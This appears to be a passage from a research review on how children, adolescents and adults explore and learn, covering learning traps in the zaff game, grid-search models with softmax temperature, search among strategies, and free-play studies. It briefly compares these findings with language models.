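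Lucas and colleagues also tested whether children reason like adults but answer more randomly. An adult model with random noise added had more than four times as much error in predicting the children's answers as a model with the children's own prior. The adolescents' answers about the dolls also count somewhat against an explanation based entirely on priors, because the adolescents started with a strong preference for character and still gave it up. But how often people give an explanation doesn't show how sure they are of it. Someone who thinks character is 60% likely and someone who thinks it is 99% likely may both cite character every time, and only the first will change her mind easily.

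The dispute affects the comparison with language models. If preschoolers do well because they know little about machines, pretraining should make a model more like the students, since it teaches the model the regularities of human writing. If they do well because they search more widely, a learner could in principle know a great deal and still do as well.

### How avoiding losses becomes a learning trap

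In the blicket experiments, the researcher chose the evidence that everyone saw. Outside the laboratory, learners have to find much of their evidence themselves, and they sometimes have to give something up to get it.

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) studied this problem with a game in which players can lose rewards by collecting evidence. The player sees 16 blocks, one at a time, and decides whether to put each on a machine or put it away. The blocks have black or white stripes or spots, which makes four types with four blocks of each. Three of the types are "zaffs". Putting a zaff on the machine earns a star for adults or a sticker for children, and putting a block of the fourth type on it loses two. If the player puts a block away, they gain and lose nothing, and they don't find out whether it was a zaff.

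Suppose only white striped blocks are bad, so the true rule uses two features. A player who has gained from a black striped block and lost on a white striped one may well decide that all white blocks are bad.

| Block | What it really does | What "white is bad" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Black spotted | Gains one | Gains one |
| Black striped | Gains one | Gains one |
| White striped | Loses two | Loses two |
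| White spotted | Gains one | Loses two |

The simple rule is wrong only about the white spotted blocks, and a player who believes it never tries one. Everything she does try agrees with the rule, so she has no reason to doubt it. This is a learning trap, a false belief that survives because it stops the learner from trying what would correct it. For example, someone who has one frightening flight may stop flying and never find out that most flights are uneventful. The psychologists Rich and Gureckis demonstrated learning traps in adults in 2018.

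Players start with four stars. Someone who knew the true rule from the start would finish with 16, and someone who followed a one-feature rule perfectly would finish with 12, so trying a suspect block can raise a player's score. The first time a white spotted block appears, three more are still to come. If it is a zaff, a player who tries it gains one star now and three later, and if not, she loses two. On average, she benefits from trying it only if its chance of being a zaff is more than one in three, so she should try it if she thinks the chance is higher than that. For the last such block, the chance has to be more than two in three, because she has no later blocks on which to use what she learns.

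In Study 1, 42 adults took part online. At the end, only 10% gave the correct two-feature rule, while 69% gave a one-feature rule. They had put 59% of the zaffs on the machine.

In Study 2, 70% of 64 children aged 4 to 7 gave the correct rule, but this figure means very little because the researchers excluded 31 other children whose final answers contradicted something they had seen during the game. A child who had tried all four types was therefore counted only if she classified all four correctly, so every such child in the sample gave the correct rule by definition. When the researchers included the 31, younger and older children no longer differed significantly in learning the rule, though the other results were similar. Study 3 is the better test because it dropped this requirement and treated children and adults alike.

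### Trying blocks that look bad

Study 3 had 64 children aged 4 to 7 and 45 adults. For each of the first four blocks, players decided whether to try the block and then guessed whether it was a zaff before seeing the result. This let Liquin and Gopnik separate what players expected from what they were willing to risk.

The age groups' guesses did not reliably differ, but children were much more likely than adults to try a block they had guessed was bad. According to the fitted model, the chance of doing so was 75.7% for 4- and 5-year-olds, 28.5% for 6- and 7-year-olds, and 6.3% for adults. The children understood the stakes, since 95% of them had correctly answered that a bad block would lose them two stickers.

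The youngest children learned more as a result. Their odds of ending with the two-feature rule rather than a one-feature rule were about ten times those of adults, and older children's odds were more than three times those of adults. Each additional block a player tried roughly doubled the odds of finding the correct rule, and age made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for the number of blocks tried. Only trying the two kinds of zaff that shared a feature with the bad type helped, as one would expect if these players escaped the trap by collecting the missing evidence.

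Knowing the rule didn't leave the children with more rewards than the adults. The 4- and 5-year-olds finished with 8.75 stickers on average, the 6- and 7-year-olds with 10.53, and the adults with 11.16 stars. The youngest children lost stickers while gathering evidence and then had few blocks left on which to use what they had learned.

Liquin and Gopnik conclude that children expect the same losses as adults but are more willing to risk them, so the difference lies in motivation rather than inference. The guesses don't fully establish this, because they show only which outcome a player thought more likely, not by how much. A child who gives a block a 40% chance of being a zaff and an adult who gives it 10% will both guess that it is bad, but by the calculation above, trying it early in the game is worthwhile only for the child. Liquin and Gopnik acknowledge that children may have been less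 certain than adults, in which case some of their exploration was aimed at reducing uncertainty. The flatter beliefs that might explain the blicket results could then also explain some of the risks children took here.

### Swapping the evidence

In Study 4, Liquin and Gopnik gave 64 four- and five-year-olds and 70 adults one of two fixed sets of blocks to test, instead of letting them choose. The child-like set included all four types. The adult-like set left out the block that people in the trap avoid, a zaff that shared a feature with the bad type.

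If adults miss the two-feature rule because they reason differently from children, they should still miss it when given complete evidence. If children prefer complicated rules, they should choose the two-feature rule even when the evidence is ambiguous. If the difference comes from what each group tries, children given the adults' evidence should learn what adults normally learn, and vice versa.

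| Share giving the two-feature rule | Child-like evidence | Adult-like evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4 and 5 | 59% | 16% |
| Adults | 43% | 6% |

The evidence made a large difference in both groups. When given the adult-like set, most children chose a one-feature rule, as most adults did. This is the strongest result in the paper because the researchers assigned the evidence at random, whereas in Study 3 the players who tried more blocks might have differed in other ways.

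Children did somewhat better than adults with either set. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a study this size could miss a modest advantage in reasoning. The conditions also differed. Children played in person, and the researchers sorted the tested blocks into good and bad piles that stayed in view. Adults watched videos and had no such reminder.

Study 4 also gave the best reason to doubt that the children were looking for information. After the test, the researchers told everyone the rule, demonstrated it, and let them play four more blocks for stickers or stars. There was almost nothing left to find out, yet the children put 57% of the bad blocks on the machine, compared with 7% for adults. They weren't acting at random, because they never put away a good block. Liquin and Gopnik suggest that making the machine do something may be a reward in itself, even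 when the result is a sad face. A child who plays this way will come across the evidence needed to escape the trap without looking for it.

Many children also failed to apply what they had learned to blocks of a new colour. In Study 2, the share who applied the two-feature rule fell from 70% to 25% when the blocks changed from yellow to blue, and more than a third answered in some other pattern altogether. In Study 3, the children's advantage over adults on blocks of the new colour wasn't statistically significant. Many children may have learned which of the four types were good without forming a general rule about white stripes. The preschoolers in the blicket experiments, in contrast, did apply a rule to new blocks.

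Children did better than adults with the blickets because they drew different conclusions from the same events, but their advantage with the zaffs came from what they chose to try. When children and adults saw the same zaff events, they drew similar conclusions. This may be because the combination rule contradicts adults' long experience with devices such as light switches and doorbells, while few adults have strong expectations about spots and stripes on wooden blocks.

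### Continuing to sample

Children also keep trying poor options when the choices are much simpler. Liquin and Gopnik review games in which each option always pays the same amount, for example three candies or eight. Adults try the options briefly and then stay with the best one. In experiments by Sumner and colleagues (2019) and by Blanco and Sloutsky (2021), children as young as three were more likely than adults to keep choosing both good and bad options.

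This wastes candy as long as the payoffs stay the same, but an adult who has stopped trying an option can't discover that it has improved. In another of the 2019 studies by Sumner and colleagues, children aged 5 to 12 were more likely than adults to notice when the rewards changed. Children had the same advantage with the zaffs, except that here the adults' belief was true when they formed it.

Blanco and Sloutsky's title, *Systematic exploration and uncertainty dominate young children's choices*, points to a problem with describing such behaviour as high temperature. A child who works through four options in order picks each a quarter of the time, as someone choosing at random would. A softmax model without a term for this pattern would assign both a very high temperature, although the child is following a plan. The same problem arises for models fitted to wider age ranges.

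### A task in which moving on sooner doesn't help

Harhen, Budiono and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood*, found a case in which children explored more widely but gained no advantage in learning. In their experiment, 252 people aged 8 to 25 played a game in which they mined gems on a series of planets. The first dig on each planet yields about 100 gems, and each further dig yields fewer. Players can dig again or fly to a new planet, which takes much longer than digging, and they cannot return to a planet they have left.

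Nobody told the players that there were three types of planet. On average, each dig yields 80% as many gems as the previous one on a rich planet, 50% on a neutral planet and 20% on a poor one. Four digs might bring 100, 83, 65 and 53 gems on a rich planet, and 100, 18, 4 and 1 on a poor one. Each new planet has an 80% chance of being the same type as the last.

The best policy is to leave when the next dig would yield less than the player could earn on average in the same time elsewhere. To predict the next dig's yield, the player has to recognise the type of planet. Someone who lumps all the planets together might expect each dig to yield half as much as the one before. After a first dig of 100 gems on a rich planet, she would expect 50 instead of 80, and she might leave too soon.

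Harhen and colleagues compared two models of each player. One treats all planets as a single type. The other can add types, and after N planets it assigns a probability of α/(N + α) to the next planet being a new type. With α = 0.2, which they chose because it recovered the real types best in simulations, this probability is 17% after one planet and 2% after ten. They calculated an 88% probability that the model with several types best described more adults than the single-type model did, and an 83% probability that the single-type model best described more children. Adolescents fell in between. The trend was modest, and people of the same age varied a great deal.

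Younger players left planets sooner, mainly rich ones, and so had time to visit more planets. By the usual definition they were exploring more broadly, but their choices differed less between types of planet. Harhen and colleagues suggest that leaving early is broad exploration and staying longer is deep exploration. Visiting many planets shows a player how good planets are on average, but the player has to stay and dig to learn how a rich planet runs down. In the zaff game, by contrast, trying one more kind of block was enough to expose a false rule. More exploration helps only if it produces the kind of evidence the learner is missing.

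Children may have known more about the planets than their choices showed. Players of all ages took longer to respond when the type of planet changed, which suggests that children noticed the difference but didn't use it in deciding when to leave. They may not have needed to, because Harhen and colleagues had arranged the sequence of planets so that treating them all alike earned about as much as telling them apart, and the simpler strategy takes less effort.

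The youngest players were also eight, so the experiment doesn't contradict the results for preschoolers, who had the largest advantage in the other two tasks. Its age range does overlap with that of the 9- to 11-year-olds, 60% of whom inferred the combination rule in the blicket task. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* reports conflicting evidence on how willingness to try alternative solutions develops, probably because the studies differ so much in their tasks, participants and measures. An experiment like Study 4 that had children and adults dig the same number of times on the same planets could show whether children distinguish the types less well because they leave too early, or leave early because they don't distinguish them.

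## Models fitted to reward choices from age 5 to 55

If search cools with age as it does in annealing, people of different ages should search differently in the same game. But a player who tries many options might be curious, careless or bad at predicting rewards, and we can't tell which from the number of options alone. Giron and colleagues therefore combined three experiments and fitted the same model of choice to all 281 players.

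### Sixty-four tiles and twenty-five choices

The game board is a grid of 64 tiles, each hiding a reward. One tile is face up at the start, and the player then makes 25 choices. Each time, the player either turns over a new tile or chooses a face-up one again, which gives almost the same reward as before. Neighbouring tiles have similar rewards, so high rewards cluster in some areas and low rewards in others. The highest average reward varies between 35 and 45 points from round to round, so players can't tell whether they have found the best tile.

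A good player looks for a promising area, searches it for a high tile, and spends the remaining choices on that tile. The model describes each choice in three steps. The player first predicts the reward of every tile from those already seen, which Giron and colleagues call generalisation. The predicted similarity between the rewards of two tiles at distance d is

k = exp(−d²/2λ²)

where λ sets how far the player generalises. At λ = 1, the predicted correlation is 0.61 for neighbours and 0.01 for tiles three steps apart. The researchers generated the boards with λ = 4, which gives 0.97 and 0.75.

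The other two steps are the uncertainty bonus, weighted by β, and the softmax rule with temperature T, both introduced earlier.

Suppose a player with λ = 1 has seen a single tile, whose reward is one unit above average. On the model's scale, a tile the player knows nothing about has a predicted reward of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. If we ignore the small variation in payoffs, a neighbour of the known tile has a predicted reward of 0.61 and an uncertainty of √(1 − 0.61²), or about 0.80.

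| Tile | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Value at β = 0.2 | Value at β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tile | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Its neighbour | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Distant tile | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If these were the only three tiles, a player with β = 0.2 and a low temperature (T = 0.03) would almost always go back to the known tile. With β raised to 0.6, the same player would choose the neighbour 94% of the time. With β still at 0.2 but T raised to 0.2, the player would choose the known tile 75% of the time, the neighbour 23% and the distant tile 1%. But the real board has dozens of distant tiles, and at that temperature the player would choose one of fifty distant tiles nearly as often as the known tile.

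A strong uncertainty bonus and a high temperature both make players leave a good tile. A player with a strong bonus turns over many new tiles and hardly ever goes back to a poor one, because there is nothing left to learn from it, while a player with a high temperature sometimes does go back. Generalisation affects where players go after a good or a bad reward.

Giron and colleagues fitted each model to each player's choices in all rounds but one, then tested its predictions on the remaining round. The full model predicted choices better than versions that lacked generalisation or the uncertainty bonus, or that replaced softmax with a simpler kind of randomness. Its advantage was less clear for 5- and 6-year-olds.

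### More tiles, but no better finds

Younger children turned over more different tiles than older players did. A player choosing at random would turn over about 21 different tiles in 25 choices, because some choices would be repeats. The 5- and 6-year-olds turned over more than that, so random choice alone can't explain their behaviour.

Exploring lowered the younger players' scores. Average reward rose with age (a correlation of 0.51). Among children aged 5 to 8, it even fell towards the end of a round, when players do best to return to the highest tile they have found. This is consistent with the theory of an exploratory childhood, in which a child may give up reward for information. But the youngest players also found lower maximum rewards than older players did, even though they turned over more tiles.

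This result is awkward for the theory, because the children's wider search didn't bring the benefit that is supposed to justify it. One reason may be that the youngest players strongly preferred tiles next to the one they had just chosen, which usually give a similar reward. The share of choices that went further away hardly changed with age. Older players also responded more to rewards, staying close after a high one and moving away after a low one. *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood*, which used a movement game, reports that older children likewise made larger adjustments after a failure and found the high-reward zone sooner.

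*Development of directed and random exploration in children* (Meder, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives no sign that exploring more taught children more about the board as a whole. In the last round, after 15 choices, 102 children aged 4 to 9 predicted the rewards of five tiles they hadn't seen. On a scale from 0 to 50, the younger half were off by 16.5 points on average and the older half by 11.5. The younger half did worse than random guessing, partly because almost a third of their predictions were at one end of the scale or the other. This isn't a pure test of knowledge, because moving a slider to the right shade of red may be hard for a small child.

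The grid may also be poorly suited to showing the benefits of exploring, because rewards stay the same throughout a round and no hidden rule contradicts what adults expect. Meder and colleagues suggest that continued exploring could help if good tiles turned bad, which fits the finding that children notice changes in reward that adults miss. The grid results therefore don't contradict the experiments with blickets and zaffs, but they count against any general claim that children find better options because they try more of them.

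### Where the changes level off

To find out when exploration changes, Giron and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each parameter, one before and one after an age that they estimated from the data. Generalisation rose until about 13, directed exploration fell until about 9, and temperature fell until about 8. They found no credible change after those ages. The ages are uncertain, with a range of about 8 to 20 for generalisation but only 7 to 9 for temperature.

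Some of these data come from Schulz and colleagues, who compared children aged 7 to 11 with adults in 2019. They found no difference in random exploration, but the children generalised less and did more directed exploration. Meder and colleagues then studied younger children to see whether temperature had already fallen by age 7. They compared the typical values from both experiments and how well the model predicted choices, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect).

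| Players | λ | β | T | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half, about 6 (Meder and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Older half, about 8 (Meder and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Aged 7 to 8 (Schulz and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Aged 9 to 11 (Schulz and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Adults (Schulz and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

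The drop in temperature is large. If one tile is worth 0.1 more than another, a player at T = 0.18 prefers it 64% of the time, and a player at T = 0.04 does so 92% of the time. Meder and colleagues' data supported a link between temperature and age 46 times as strongly as no link. The evidence for and against a link between directed exploration and age was evenly balanced, so their experiment doesn't establish that directed exploration declines between ages 4 and 9.

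The table also fits poorly with the idea that directed exploration stops falling at age 9, since children aged 9 to 11 still had twice the adults' uncertainty bonus. Giron and colleagues' estimate allows for the decline stopping as late as 11, which would reduce the conflict. Adult values also vary between experiments. Adults in earlier experiments with similar boards had a typical β of 0.40, which is closer to the older children's 0.50 than to the 0.24 of the adults in the table.

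Players of every age generalised much less than the smoother boards warranted. A λ of 0.41 implies a correlation of only 0.05 between neighbouring tiles, and the adults' 0.83 implies 0.48, compared with a true value of 0.97. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because Meder and colleagues cite simulations in which generalising too little does better than generalising too much, and sometimes better than matching the board exactly. But the youngest players learn so little about neighbouring tiles that they have no strong reason to prefer them, so their preference may come from something the model leaves out, such as how easy it is to tap the next tile.

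### A search among strategies

Giron and colleagues suggest that cooling applies to more than the randomness of choices. They describe development as a search for a good way of learning, with large changes in childhood and small adjustments later. Cooling of this kind resembles lowering a model's learning rate during training more than lowering its sampling temperature.

To test the idea, they took 100 values of each of the three parameters and simulated 100 rounds of the game with each of the million combinations. A combination's average reward is its height on a landscape of strategies. They then started search programs at the parameter values of the 5- and 6-year-olds and ran each one for 1,500 steps.

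One program uses simulated annealing. The other uses stochastic hill climbing, which looks at all the neighbouring combinations and picks one with the softmax rule, so better combinations are more likely to be picked. Each program has its own temperature, which controls movement between strategies and is separate from the T that describes a player's choices of tile. The researchers tried three cooling schedules. At the halfway point, the program's temperature is still about half its starting value under linear cooling, but already near 0.001 under fast cooling.

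Fast and exponential cooling generally did better than linear cooling. The best program, hill climbing with fast cooling, also followed the path closest to the human one. None of the programs found strategies that reliably earned more than those of adults aged 25 to 55.

At around 14 to 17, people diverge from the best program, settling on less generalisation and less directed exploration without scoring detectably fewer points. Giron and colleagues suggest that people do this to save mental effort, since predicting from many past observations and keeping track of uncertainty are both demanding. In other experiments, people did less directed exploration under time pressure or while holding other things in memory, which supports part of this explanation. But nobody measured effort in the grid task, so the explanation remains a guess.

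The early part of the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The programs started from the children's values, and adults play the game well, so any process that gradually improved the children's strategies would probably move in a similar direction. All the programs also reduced their randomness over time. Without a program that only accepted improvements, the comparison can't show that people need early randomness to reach good strategies.

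The youngest players' estimates also varied more than adults' did, as one would expect if each child were trying out strategies. But their estimates are less precise, because the model predicts young children's choices poorly and most of the youngest played fewer rounds. That imprecision would make the estimates vary more even if the children were all alike.

### Reheating in adolescence

Like Gopnik and colleagues, Giron and colleagues suggest that exploration may increase again in adolescence, mainly in social learning. They note that the human path diverges from the program's at about that age, when the brain may go through a second period of high plasticity.

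Their own data show no reheating. A new round of search among strategies should produce larger changes in the parameters, and a new round of random exploration should raise T, but neither effect appeared. They acknowledge finding only minor changes during adolescence on their task, which had no social element.

Evidence from daily life is harder to interpret. *Real-World Exploration Increases Across Adolescence* tracked 58 people aged 13 to 27 in New York City for three months and measured how much their movements varied from day to day. Older teenagers may explore the city more because they are more curious, but they also have more money and need less permission.

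### Randomness that ignores value

Softmax makes bad mistakes rarer than small ones. With three options worth 6, 4 and 1 points, a player at T = 1 picks the worst about 0.6% of the time. A player who instead chooses the best option 90% of the time and picks at random among all three otherwise would pick the worst 3.3% of the time. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* calls these random picks value-free random exploration. They take little effort because the player needn't remember anything about the options.

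In the apple-picking game described earlier, one tree had visibly poor apples, and choosing it was the best sign of blind picking. Children aged 8 and 9 chose it about as often as adolescents aged 12 and 13, while adolescents aged 16 and 17 chose it less often. The researchers found no age difference in the preference for completely new trees, and no reliable difference in exploration driven by uncertainty.

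This puts the fall in randomness several years later than the grid task does. The two tasks may capture different kinds of randomness, since a person can stop making small errors of judgement at 8 but still occasionally pick blindly until 15. Sampling may also contribute, because the apple study recruited from schools in disadvantaged parts of London, while the younger children in the grid experiments were recruited at Berlin museums. If reheating affected choices of this kind, randomness should rise in early adolescence, but it did not in either case.

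### Novelty and uncertainty pull apart

On the grid, an unseen tile is both new and uncertain. The fitted model would therefore estimate a high uncertainty bonus for a child who enjoys turning tiles over, whether or not she wanted to learn where the best rewards were. Meder and colleagues noticed that some children were visibly excited when they revealed a tile.

In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) used a game to separate the effects of novelty and uncertainty on exploration in 122 people aged 8 to 27. In each block, a different creature hid coins in three places, and the player repeatedly chose between two of them. Usually, two of the places had appeared in earlier blocks and the third was new. Each creature had its own favourite places, so a player could be just as uncertain about a familiar place as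 about a new one.

When two places seemed about equally good, children, adolescents and adults all chose the newer one about 59% of the time. But children chose the more uncertain place 53% of the time, adolescents 49% and adults 42%. The children's figure wasn't significantly above chance, so the difference came from older players avoiding uncertainty rather than from children seeking it.

Children took longer when they chose an uncertain place, which suggests that they could keep track of uncertainty even though they ignored it in their choices. Harhen and colleagues also found that players of all ages used uncertainty to guide their decisions in the planet game, even when younger players didn't distinguish the types of planet.

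Younger children may seek uncertainty. According to *Beyond Rewards*, American children aged 3 to 8 choose uncertain options at very high rates, even when they lose rewards by doing so and have been told to pursue them. A preference that is strong at 5 and gone by 10 would fit the early fall in directed exploration on the grid. But adults on the grid had a positive uncertainty bonus, and adults looking for coins had a negative one, so a person's β depends partly on the game. Players have to try unknown tiles to do well on a board of 64, but the information they gain by exploring is less useful when there are only three hiding places and 15 turns.

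### Exploring when it is useful

In *Charting the expansion of strategic exploratory behavior during adolescence*, Somerville, Sasse and colleagues (2017) gave the Horizon Task to 149 people aged 12 to 28 and measured how much more each person sought information when many choices remained than when few did. This strategic directed exploration emerged during adolescence and then stayed level. The age difference arose partly because adolescents gave more weight to immediate reward than to new information. Strategic random exploration, the extra noise that appears when more choices remain, was about the same at all ages.

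This is compatible with a decline in total exploration. Suppose a child picks the less familiar option half the time, however many choices remain, while an adult picks it 30% of the time with one choice left and 50% of the time with six. The adult explores less overall, but only the adult explores strategically. *The structure and development of explore-exploit decision making* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which younger participants were less strategic than adults but more exploratory and flexible.

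The apple-picking study supports Somerville and colleagues only weakly. Only its oldest group clearly favoured new trees more when more picks remained, but this effect didn't differ significantly between groups. Robert Wilson, one of Somerville's co-authors, suggested in Medical Xpress' *Research says teens, young adults explore differently* (2017) that strategic exploration may depend on the prefrontal cortex, which develops through adolescence, but said their paper had no direct evidence for this.

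If he is right, planning and control improve one kind of exploration as they develop, whereas Gopnik emphasises what is lost as control develops. An adult may be less willing than a child to try an odd option for its own sake, but better at recognising when trying it would be useful.

### Exploration or error

Researchers can test whether a high fitted temperature reflects exploration or error by removing the reason to explore. In *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*, participants also saw what the option they hadn't chosen would have paid, so they had little reason to pick the worse one for information. Choices still became less noisy between adolescence and adulthood, which suggests that much of this change is a decline in error. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues, 2024) linked falling noise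 to more sophisticated choices and better performance.

Other evidence suggests that some of the noise is useful. In the apple-picking game, players picked blindly more often when they had six picks than when they had one. Carelessness alone wouldn't obviously explain this, because a careless player has no reason to be more careless when information is worth more.

A fitted temperature can also be high because the model is wrong. The model's accuracy was only 0.09 for Meder and colleagues' younger group, so it left most of their behaviour unexplained. Some of that behaviour may have followed a plan, such as trying the options in order. Meder and colleagues found the same decline in temperature after accounting for differences in accuracy, so poor fit is less likely to explain the whole decline. This check doesn't show what the children were doing, however.

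Temperature does not seem to be a fully stable property of a person, because it carries over only partly from one game to another. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, parameters for exploration or noise fell between ages 8 and 17 in several tasks, and people with high values in one task tended to have high values in another. For two thirds of the pairs of tasks, however, the agreement was significantly lower than it would be for a player whose parameters carried over perfectly. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* compared two games played by over 500 people. Even after the researchers allowed for imprecise estimates, the correlation between the temperature-like parameters was about 0.35, so one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

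Several experiments have found that choices become more predictable as children grow up, but none of the fitted temperatures can be read as a general measure of how widely a child searches.

### Different people at different ages

Giron and colleagues tested each person at only one age, so the fitted curves show differences between age groups, not how any one child changed. A group average can fall smoothly even when individual children change suddenly at different ages. This kind of study therefore can't observe the large early changes in strategy that the cooling account predicts within each child.

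The groups were also tested differently. The youngest children mostly played six rounds on a tablet for stickers. The 150 participants in the new experiment, mainly adolescents, played ten rounds on a computer for a fixed hourly payment, in a session with ten other tasks. The researchers found no reliable differences between the three experiments where ages overlapped, but the new experiment included no 5-year-olds. Adulthood is also thinly covered, with everyone aged 25 to 55 in a single group of at most 50 people.

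Following the same children for years would bring a different problem, because they would get better at the game with practice. Giron and colleagues found no reliable improvement from round to round at any age, which suggests that the youngest didn't merely need longer to get used to the task. Playing it again every year might still teach children something. Giron and colleagues suggest using tasks that differ enough to prevent practice from carrying over but measure the same aspects of learning. The weak agreement between temperatures in different games shows that such tasks will be hard to design.

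## Records of free play, where older children often explore more widely

Most experiments in which temperature falls with age offer children points or prizes. When children have nothing to win, the trend often reverses, with younger children repeating themselves and older children trying more things. These records of free play are the strongest behavioural evidence against the idea that search simply narrows as children grow up.

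### A kitchen game without points

Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, gave a tablet game to 105 children aged from just under 2 to 12. Players take food from a refrigerator, cook it in various ways, add salt or pepper, and feed it to one of two monsters with fixed tastes. The brown monster, for example, dislikes raw lemons but loves blended ones. The game has no points or assigned goals. The researcher showed each child one touch and gave no other guidance.

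To measure how varied the play was, Pelz and Kidd listed the objects each child touched in the first five minutes and compressed the list with gzip, which replaces repeated stretches with short references, so repetitive lists shrink more. Older children touched the screen more often, which made their lists longer, so the researchers statistically controlled for the number of touches. After this adjustment, the compressed file size rose with age. Age accounted for only about 14% of the variation, and the youngest children differed especially widely from one another.

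File size combines several aspects of play, since it can rise when a child repeats herself less, tries more objects or moves between them less predictably. Suppose a child makes 80 choices among eight foods, and each choice takes three bits to record. If she goes through all eight in the same order ten times, an ideal compressor needs 24 bits for the first round and a short instruction to repeat it. If another child picks at random between two foods, her 80 choices need one bit each, or 80 bits in total. This second child scores higher, though she has tried only a quarter as many foods.

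Picking at random among all eight foods gives the largest file, at 240 bits. If young children's actions were more random than older children's, their files should have been larger, but they were smaller. A large file doesn't show that the older children searched well, so a separate count of the different objects found per touch is more useful for judging that. Older children found more, although age explained less than 5% of the variation.

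The toddlers in the sample may also have been unusual. Pelz and Kidd excluded 27 of the 132 children they tested, 21 of them for stopping before five minutes. The reported ages imply that the excluded children were under three on average. A toddler who quickly tried everything and left would be missing from the results.

### Staying, switching and stopping

*Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure that separates repetition from variety. The researchers combined five studies, with 662 play sessions by 432 children aged 3 to 11, and coded each action as staying with the same thing, switching to another or ending the session. If a child clicks a toy's fan three times, then its light, then the fan again, and stops, the record contains two stays (40%), two switches (40%) and one end (20%).

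Across all sessions, older children stayed less (r = −0.18) and switched more (r = 0.16), but age explains only about 3% of the variation in either score. The trend came entirely from one kind of task, in which children clicked on the parts of an unfamiliar on-screen toy.

| Task | Sessions | Age and staying | Age and switching | Age and ending | What counts as staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
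| Novel toys | 428 | −0.25 | 0.29 | −0.19 | Clicking the same part again |
| Themed envelopes | 163 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.13 | Choosing another item from the same colour set, or the same item again |
| Science facts | 71 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.23 | Choosing the same topic again |

Only the three correlations for the toys are statistically significant. The other tasks had fewer sessions, but 163 sessions would probably have been enough to detect a correlation with switching as strong as 0.29. The narrower age range for the envelopes, 5 to 8, may have weakened any trend.

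The tasks also differ in what a child gains by staying with one option. Clicking the same part of a toy mostly repeats an effect she has already seen. In the science game, choosing the same topic brings a new fact, up to a limit of five. In the envelope task, the experimenter began by asking how the things in envelopes of one colour might go together, so a child who kept to that colour may have been trying to answer the question.

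Using a similar game of facts, Jirout and Evans (2023), in *Exploring to learn*, found a slight trend in the opposite direction. Their 90 players, aged 4 to 10, repeated the previous topic on about a fifth of their clicks, and this share rose slightly with age. They also cite a 1984 study by Vandenberg, in which children aged 4 to 12 tended to look briefly at every toy before returning to some of them, and older children explored in more depth. Older children may therefore just be quicker to leave something when it has nothing new, rather than having a general preference for switching.

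Colantonio and colleagues write that older children stop earlier, because the end score rose with age across all sessions (r = 0.12). A session ends only once, so a higher end score means fewer actions before stopping. In the toy tasks, however, the end score fell with age, which means older children took more actions before stopping. The overall correlation probably reflects differences between the tasks, because the children in the toy tasks were the youngest on average. Longer sessions give a child more chances to find new parts, but switching in the toy tasks still rose with age after the researchers accounted for the end score.

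Colantonio and colleagues also counted the distinct actions in the toy tasks, because a child can switch often without exploring broadly. A child who alternates between the fan and the light, for example, switches every time but tries only two parts. The number of distinct actions also rose with age.

Older children also learned more about the toys. After playing with both toys, children answered questions about where to click to produce each of a toy's four effects, and their scores rose with age (r = 0.30). This doesn't show that broader exploration caused the better learning, because older children would probably remember more even if everyone clicked on the same parts.

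### Preschoolers with real toys

Bass and Bonawitz (2024), in *Early environments and exploration in the preschool years*, found a similar trend with physical toys that had hidden functions, such as a button that played music. They pooled data from four experiments in their laboratory, with 278 children aged just under 4 to almost 6. Older children tended to perform more distinct actions (r = 0.17).

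Whether older children explore more widely depends somewhat on the measure. Bass and Bonawitz tested six measures of preschoolers' play against age, including the number of different actions per second, but reported a reliable link only for the total number of different actions. That total was related about as strongly to neighbourhood income, with children from poorer areas performing more different actions (r = −0.19).

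An adult's demonstration may have contributed to the younger children's repetition, since younger children may be more inclined to repeat what they have just seen. In three of the four experiments, which supplied 248 of the 278 children, an experimenter first pointed out one function of the toy. In the toy tasks analysed by Colantonio and colleagues, every child first watched a teacher set off a function, deliberately or by accident. The kitchen game is a useful check because its players saw only one touch, and the younger ones were still more repetitive. Its result is also more independent, since Bass and Bonawitz both worked on the later paper by Colantonio and colleagues.

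### Losing track of what one has tried

Pelz and Kidd suspect that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, explains much of the change. A young child may need to see an effect several times before she remembers what caused it, while an older child can keep several possibilities in mind and compare them.

In *Developmental Differences in a Naturalistic Exploration Task*, Wan, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) let 41 children aged 7 to 14 and 42 adults freely explore a virtual furniture store of 4,216 square metres. The two groups travelled similar distances, but adults visited 93% of the locations and looked at 43% of the objects, while children visited 73% of the locations and looked at 30% of the objects. The children retraced their steps more often and spent longer looking at each object (0.61 seconds, compared with 0.47 for adults).

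Wan and colleagues conclude that developing memory systems may largely limit how much children explore. Backtracking and slow encoding together accounted for more than half of the variation explained by their model of the children's exploration, while age added only 0.1% on its own. This is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because someone who retraces her steps over a fixed distance must cover less new ground. Backtracking therefore partly describes narrow exploration instead of explaining it. Similarly, with the same total looking time, longer looks would mean 23% fewer objects, and the actual gap was 30%. Children may also go back to things they like, so a separate memory test would help.

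Adults don't always explore more than children when both can explore freely. Jirout and Evans cite a 2022 experiment by Hart and colleagues in which children explored more than adults overall, and more creatively, but less efficiently.

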